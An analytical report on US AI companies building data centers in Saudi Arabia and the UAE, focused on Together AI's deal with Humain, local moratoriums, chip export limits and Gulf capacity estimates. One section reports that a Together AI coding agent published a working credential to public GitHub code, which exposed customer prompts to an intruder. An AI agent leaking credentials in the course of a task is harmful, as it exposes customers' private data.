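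The objection is stronger for Together AI's project because its landlord is a state company chaired by the crown prince. Most customers would have nothing of interest to Saudi security agencies. The danger is greatest for a few, such as a London law firm that asks a model to summarize a Saudi exile's asylum claim. Together AI could largely remove that danger by letting customers keep their requests out of Saudi Arabia, even when its other sites are full.

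### Together AI's leaked prompts

A more ordinary danger is that Together AI will leak data by mistake. On 21 November 2026, it published *Security event* (2026), a notice that someone had obtained prompts from its shared inference service. *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) describes what happened.

To test software, Together AI had collected samples of customers' requests to three models, mainly on four days in June and July. It stored them in a private collection on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and data. One of the company's AI coding agents then put a working credential for that collection into public code on GitHub. An automated scan found the mistake and the company reversed it, but an intruder had already used the credential to download the samples.

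The intruder searched the prompts for passwords and other credentials and tried some of them, including five decoys that the security company Dragos had planted. Between July and November, Dragos researcher HD Moore had sent AI services about two million prompts containing decoys and tracking links. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports that three providers were breached and that some services kept prompts despite a "zero data retention" setting that is supposed to prevent this.

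The leak had no known link to Saudi Arabia. Together AI collected the samples before it announced the Humain deal, and the intruder got in through a credential on a public website, not through a data center. The same mistake could have exposed prompts from customers in any country.

The leak still matters to the Saudi project because Together AI would run its software there too. The company had kept real prompts for testing and protected them with a credential that one coding agent could expose. It has since taken sensible steps, hiring outside investigators, beginning to check code changes for credentials and starting to move to credentials that expire quickly or open fewer systems. It says it has found no other leaks and understands that the intruder's copy has been deleted, though a customer can't easily verify that.

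Together AI also made zero data retention the default for new accounts and advised existing customers with sensitive prompts to turn it on. The setting would also help in Saudi Arabia, since thieves and governments can't obtain prompts that nobody kept. It would not stop someone from copying a prompt while the model was answering it, and customers have to trust the provider to apply it. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) shows that this trust can be misplaced. OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to many providers, dropped three of them after Moore's findings and stopped listing 125 services as eligible for zero data retention, some only as a precaution.

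## Are other AI companies building abroad for the same reason?

Opposition at home is mostly not why other American AI companies are building abroad. Amazon, xAI, OpenAI and others announced most of their Gulf projects before local bans surged in 2026, and none appears to have blamed domestic opposition. The Gulf also has little capacity for projects that American towns turn away. Its large AI sites could add roughly 0.5 to 1.9 GW by the end of 2027, while SemiAnalysis expected 38 GW to open in the United States in 2027 alone.

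### American projects in the Gulf

The table lists the main projects in order of their first announcement.

| Company | Size | Announced | Latest reported state | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Saudi cloud region | Not published | February 2023 | Due to open in November 2026 | Customers in Saudi Arabia |
| Amazon, Saudi cloud region | $5.3 billion | March 2024 | Due to open in December 2026 | Customers in Saudi Arabia |
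| Amazon with Humain | Up to 50 MW by 2028 | May 2025 | Planned | Saudi needs and global demand |
| OpenAI and partners, UAE | 1 GW | May 2025 | First 200 MW due in late 2026 | AI for Emirati government and business |
| xAI with Humain | 500 MW | November 2025 | Framework agreement | Building faster |
| Luma AI with Humain | 100 MW | November 2025 | First capacity due in late 2027 | Computing for its video models |
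| Together AI with Humain | 250 MW | August 2026 | First chips due in November 2026 | Available power, nearby customers, shortage at home |

The Amazon and Microsoft cloud regions have the least to do with American opposition, because local demand gives both companies good reason to build them anyway. A cloud region is a group of data centers that offers most of a company's services. Banks and ministries often need one in their own country because they can't send data abroad. Amazon named the telecom group stc and the travel company Almosafer among the Saudi organizations that will use its region.

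Amazon's other Saudi project is more like Together AI's, because it is meant to sell computing power to the world. In November 2025, Amazon and Humain planned to install up to 150,000 AI chips in Riyadh under a partnership formed in May. Amin called it the start of a "multi-gigawatt journey". Nine months later, the two companies promised only up to 50 MW by 2028. At the 2.3 kW per chip in Humain's October plan, that is enough for about 22,000 Nvidia chips, or 15% of the original maximum. Amazon's own Trainium chips may need less power, but even at 1 kW each, 50 MW would power only a third of the 150,000.

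The rest may come after 2028, or Amazon may have become more cautious after Iran attacked its data centers. Either way, a company being driven out of the United States would probably have wanted more Saudi capacity in 2026, and sooner.

OpenAI's case also suggests that AI companies aren't leaving the United States en masse. Its partners announced the Abu Dhabi campus during Trump's Gulf tour in May 2025, as part of a bargain between governments. According to The Straits Times, the UAE got access to advanced American chips in return for agreeing to cut its AI ties with China and invest in OpenAI's data centers in the United States. Oracle chairman Larry Ellison said the campus's first 1 GW would be enough to connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced AI models.

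OpenAI has since reduced its plans for other sites abroad, according to *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026), a Bloomberg report published in Arabic by Al-Eqtisadiah. The report also describes the Abu Dhabi project as going ahead, with the developer, Khazna, still expecting to open the first 200 MW in the last quarter of 2026. So OpenAI was keeping one large foreign site and reducing its plans for others while American opposition was growing fastest.

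xAI is the company that opposition might most plausibly have pushed abroad, since it had been fighting residents in Memphis over pollution. Elon Musk gave speed as the reason for the Saudi project, saying that Humain would let xAI "build that future faster", as Oladimeji (2025), in *xAI and Humain to Build 500MW Saudi Arabia Data Center*, reported. A site without organized opponents can be faster to build, so this doesn't rule out a connection. But the site would be xAI's largest outside the United States, not a replacement for Memphis, and doubts about Saudi access to American chips had held up the agreement, according to Capital Brief's *Musk’s xAI to build 500MW data centre in Saudi data with Nvidia*.

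Musk said the first phase of the planned 500 MW data center would be 50 MW, according to Argaam's *xAI, NVIDIA, HUMAIN to build 500- MW data center in Saudi Arabia* (2025), and there has been no public sign of construction since.

Luma AI, a California startup that makes video-generating models, has contracted for all of the first 100 MW from Humain's joint venture with AMD and Cisco, Amin said in Reuters' *AMD, Cisco, and Saudi’s Humain launch AI joint venture*. Humain led a $900 million investment in Luma the same month and later put $3 billion into xAI. Aramco's venture fund led Together AI's July round. All three startups took Saudi money and agreed to use Saudi data centers. Saudi investment explains their choice of country much better than American zoning disputes do, since a startup avoiding those disputes could have gone to Canada or Norway.

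The announcements also cluster around diplomatic and trade events. The Abu Dhabi campus and Amazon's first agreement with Humain were announced during Trump's tour in May 2025. Announcements about xAI, Luma and Amazon's 150,000 chips followed in the week of the crown prince's visit to Washington that November, when the Commerce Department also approved Humain's first chips. Together AI's project and Amazon's 50 MW were both announced at LEAP. Companies save good news for such occasions, so the dates don't show when they made their decisions. But six of the seven projects were public by the end of November 2025, and Together AI's was the only one first announced after the bans had spread.

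Even in its case, the press had reported the talks with Humain ten months earlier.

### Selling computing power like oil

Saudi Arabia wants foreign customers for its data centers regardless of local opposition to data centers in the US. Rajit Nanda of DataVolt compares the kingdom's future in computing to its present position in oil, according to Arab News. The idea is to run data centers on local energy and sell their output over cable to customers in places like Nairobi or Frankfurt.

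DataVolt has some of the right connections for this. It belongs to Vision Invest, the Saudi group that supported the power and water company Acwa in its early days. DataVolt is trying to cut the construction time of a $1 billion data center at NEOM, according to *Saudi Arabian data center firm races to export compute from NEOM* (Martin, 2026). The campus is at Oxagon, where NEOM promises undersea cable links to Europe and Africa.

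Nebius, a neocloud based in Amsterdam, may be the first export customer there. It signed a preliminary agreement for up to 50 MW, half of the first 100 MW, according to Telecompaper's *Nebius signs up for Humain, DataVolt project at Oxagon mega campus*. Nebius also builds in New Jersey, so it too is adding a Saudi site to American ones. The first 100 MW is not due until 2028.

The comparison with oil works for sales but not for profit. Together AI and Humain expect yearly sales of $20 million per megawatt. At that rate, 10 GW would bring in $200 billion a year, close to what Saudi Arabia has earned from oil exports in recent years. But Aramco can pump oil for a few dollars a barrel, while chips for 10 GW would cost at least $117 billion at the rate in Humain's November loan. Humain would also have to replace the chips about every five years. Much of the money would go to Nvidia and other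 American suppliers.

The UAE has a stronger version of the same offer. Karen Young, a researcher at Columbia University, told MEED that large projects are easier to permit and build there because a small group controls the funding and decisions. She also credits the country's early investment in nuclear power, which can run a data center at night. Since July, approved companies there have been able to import advanced chips without individual licenses, which Humain can't do.

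### What is planned and what is under construction

MEED's *Gulf data centre ambitions face delivery test* (2026) reports that the $153 billion regional pipeline was "still almost entirely at the design stage" in October. It may therefore be less of a competitive threat to the United States than its size suggests. TradeArabia's *GCC data centre investment surpasses $93bn* gives a lower total for the six Gulf monarchies, with more than 174 active projects. The larger figure may cover more countries or include earlier plans.

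At Amin's building cost of $11 million to $12 million per megawatt, the $153 billion planned across the Middle East would pay for about 13 GW. American developers had more than four times that much under construction in early November. They started $46.5 billion of data center construction in the first quarter of 2026, a pace that would match the Middle East's planned total in ten months. These comparisons are rough because some of the Gulf budgets may include chips. If they do, the Gulf's share of construction is even smaller.

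### The case that restrictions move data centers abroad

Jesse Marks makes the general argument in *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer*, published by the Arab Gulf States Institute (AGSI), a Washington think tank. Marks argues that AI companies want to build more than the public will accept, and that if the computers can't go into American towns, they have to go somewhere else. OpenAI alone has announced plans for 10 GW of computers with Nvidia and another 10 GW with the chip designer Broadcom, while opposition to local data centers keeps rising.

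Companies are also considering data centers in orbit and under the sea, but Marks doubts that either can provide enough capacity soon. That leaves building in other countries, and Saudi Arabia and the UAE are competing for the business. Brookings similarly warned in its paper on overseas data centers that limits on American building could send a meaningful share of future capacity abroad.

Much of Marks's evidence, though, concerns equipment and the grid rather than local opposition. The International Energy Agency estimates that about 20% of planned data centers could face delays if grid problems continue. Imports met 71% of American demand for large transformers in 2023, and new White House restrictions on foreign grid equipment could make the shortage worse. A company that went to the Gulf because it couldn't get a transformer in Ohio would be moving because of American policy, not local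 opposition.

Trump made a similar argument when he threatened to tax data centers abroad, singling out one proposed in Finland (Mollman, 2026, *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*). As that example shows, the Gulf is not the only alternative to the US. Finland has a cool climate and is in the European Union, so it would suit many of the European customers Together AI hopes to serve from Riyadh.

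The argument is strongest for the years after 2027, when governors could be pausing projects across whole states. A company choosing a site now is planning for those years, and it may want a foreign site as insurance even if none of its American projects has failed. This motive would be hard to detect, because the company would describe the move as ordinary expansion.

### What keeps them from moving

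A developer that loses a site in one American county will usually look first in another county or state, where it can keep its American lenders and needs no export license. Congress may also make building at home easier. On 19 November, the Senate passed a bipartisan bill to speed up permits for power plants and transmission lines, according to *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries* (Daly and Cooper, 2026). The bill would also make data centers pay for their energy and for transmission upgrades. The House still has to vote on it.

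Chip export licenses limit data centers in Saudi Arabia more than land or power does. The 35,000 chips the Commerce Department has approved for Humain would use only about 80 MW. A commentator quoted by Fortune (2026) thinks Humain is bringing in outside investors partly to prepare for an arrangement like the one G42 has with Washington, perhaps including majority American ownership. Such a deal could take years, and Saudi Arabia might not want to give up control.

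War has made some foreign investors more careful. Jacopo Piccilli, who advises data center operators in the region for FTI Capital Advisors, told Bloomberg that some international investors were continuing at almost the same pace while others preferred to wait. Winston Ma, a New York University professor who also invests in AI, expects the big American cloud companies to spread their sites more widely. He warns that without long-term commitments from them, the Gulf's giant projects could end up as expensive buildings with no servers.

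Gulf investors also put money into the United States. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, raised $49 billion in July for one of the largest AI funds ever, Al-Eqtisadiah reports, and Gulf states are major backers of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX. Some of that money will pay for data centers in the United States. Gulf governments that own shares in American AI companies also have a reason to want them to build wherever they can do so fastest.

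The limited supply of chips complicates the argument. Suppose Nvidia can make 100 chips, and a town blocks a data center that was going to use 10 of them. If another data center has room, Nvidia can sell the 10 chips there, and the ban changes only where the computing happens. If every other data center is full, the chips sit in a warehouse, and the world has less computing power until someone finishes a new data center.

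Chips were scarce for most of 2026, but by November there were signs of a surplus, and American data centers had almost no empty space. If these conditions continue, a blocked project is more likely to slow the AI buildout than it was a year earlier, at least until another site opens.

### Gulf capacity and blocked American projects

A rough calculation estimates how much of the lost American capacity the Gulf could replace by the end of 2027. The cautious Gulf estimate includes the first 200 MW in Abu Dhabi, the 250 MW that Humain is building in Riyadh and Dammam, and the first 50 MW of Al Moammar's contract. The high estimate assumes the whole first gigawatt in Abu Dhabi opens by then, along with all of Together AI's 250 MW, the 250 MW planned with AMD and Cisco, Humain's 84 MW Nvidia expansion and xAI's first 50 MW. It counts Riyadh and Dammam separately, although some of these projects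 probably overlap.

SemiAnalysis found 2.3 GW of US data center capacity held up by local moratoriums. A second estimate is based on the roughly $56 billion of US projects blocked in the first half of 2026. At $10 million per megawatt, the cost of the project proposed for Janesville, those projects would total 5.6 GW. If their budgets include chips and come to $21 million per megawatt, the total would be 2.7 GW.

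| Capacity | GW |
|---|---|
| Gulf by the end of 2027, cautious | 0.5 |
| Gulf by the end of 2027, everything on time | 1.9 |
| US projects held up by local moratoriums | 2.3 |
| US projects blocked in the first half of 2026 | 2.7 to 5.6 |
| US capacity expected to open in 2027 | 38 |

So even if all the planned Gulf capacity opened on time and went to displaced American customers, it could replace only part of the capacity held up by moratoriums, about a fifth on the cautious estimate.

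Both figures overstate how much has moved, because companies had planned most of the Gulf capacity before the bans spread. Only new building that opposition caused should count. Together AI's 250 MW project is the only large one publicly linked to opposition, and it equals 11% of the 2.3 GW. Since the deal had several other causes, the true share is probably well below that. Some companies may have moved without saying why, and the calculation leaves out Europe, Canada and Asia, but it would take many such projects to change the result.

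A national pause would be different, because developers could no longer move to another state. Humain hopes to have 3 GW by 2030, and the Abu Dhabi project is supposed to reach 5 GW. Their combined 8 GW is 13% of the 62.2 GW that SemiAnalysis expected the United States to add in 2028 alone. Other countries would compete for the rest, but they have their own shortages of transformers and grid connections. A pause of a year or two would therefore mostly delay the building of AI data centers, while five or ten years would give other countries time to build much more.

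### What supporters of a national pause answer

More than 230 environmental groups asked Congress for a national moratorium on data centers in December 2025. Senator Bernie Sanders called for one the same month, saying it would give democracy "a chance to catch up". He and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez followed with a bill in March 2026. The bill would also address relocation directly by restricting exports of AI computing hardware to countries without comparable safeguards.

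This is a good answer for Saudi Arabia because Humain's plans depend on American chips, so an export ban could stop Together AI's project more surely than any zoning board could stop one in Ohio. It is weaker for China, where companies could keep building with Chinese chips and might also sell those chips to the Gulf. The bill also has little chance of becoming law while Trump, who wants more data centers, can veto it.

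The answer doesn't matter to many local opponents. A family worried about noise or its water supply would be satisfied if the developer went to either Texas or Riyadh. Relocation is a bigger problem for people who oppose data centers because of the climate, since a Saudi site would cause roughly twice the carbon dioxide emissions of an American one. For those who want to slow AI itself, a local ban helps only to the extent that nobody builds the same capacity elsewhere.
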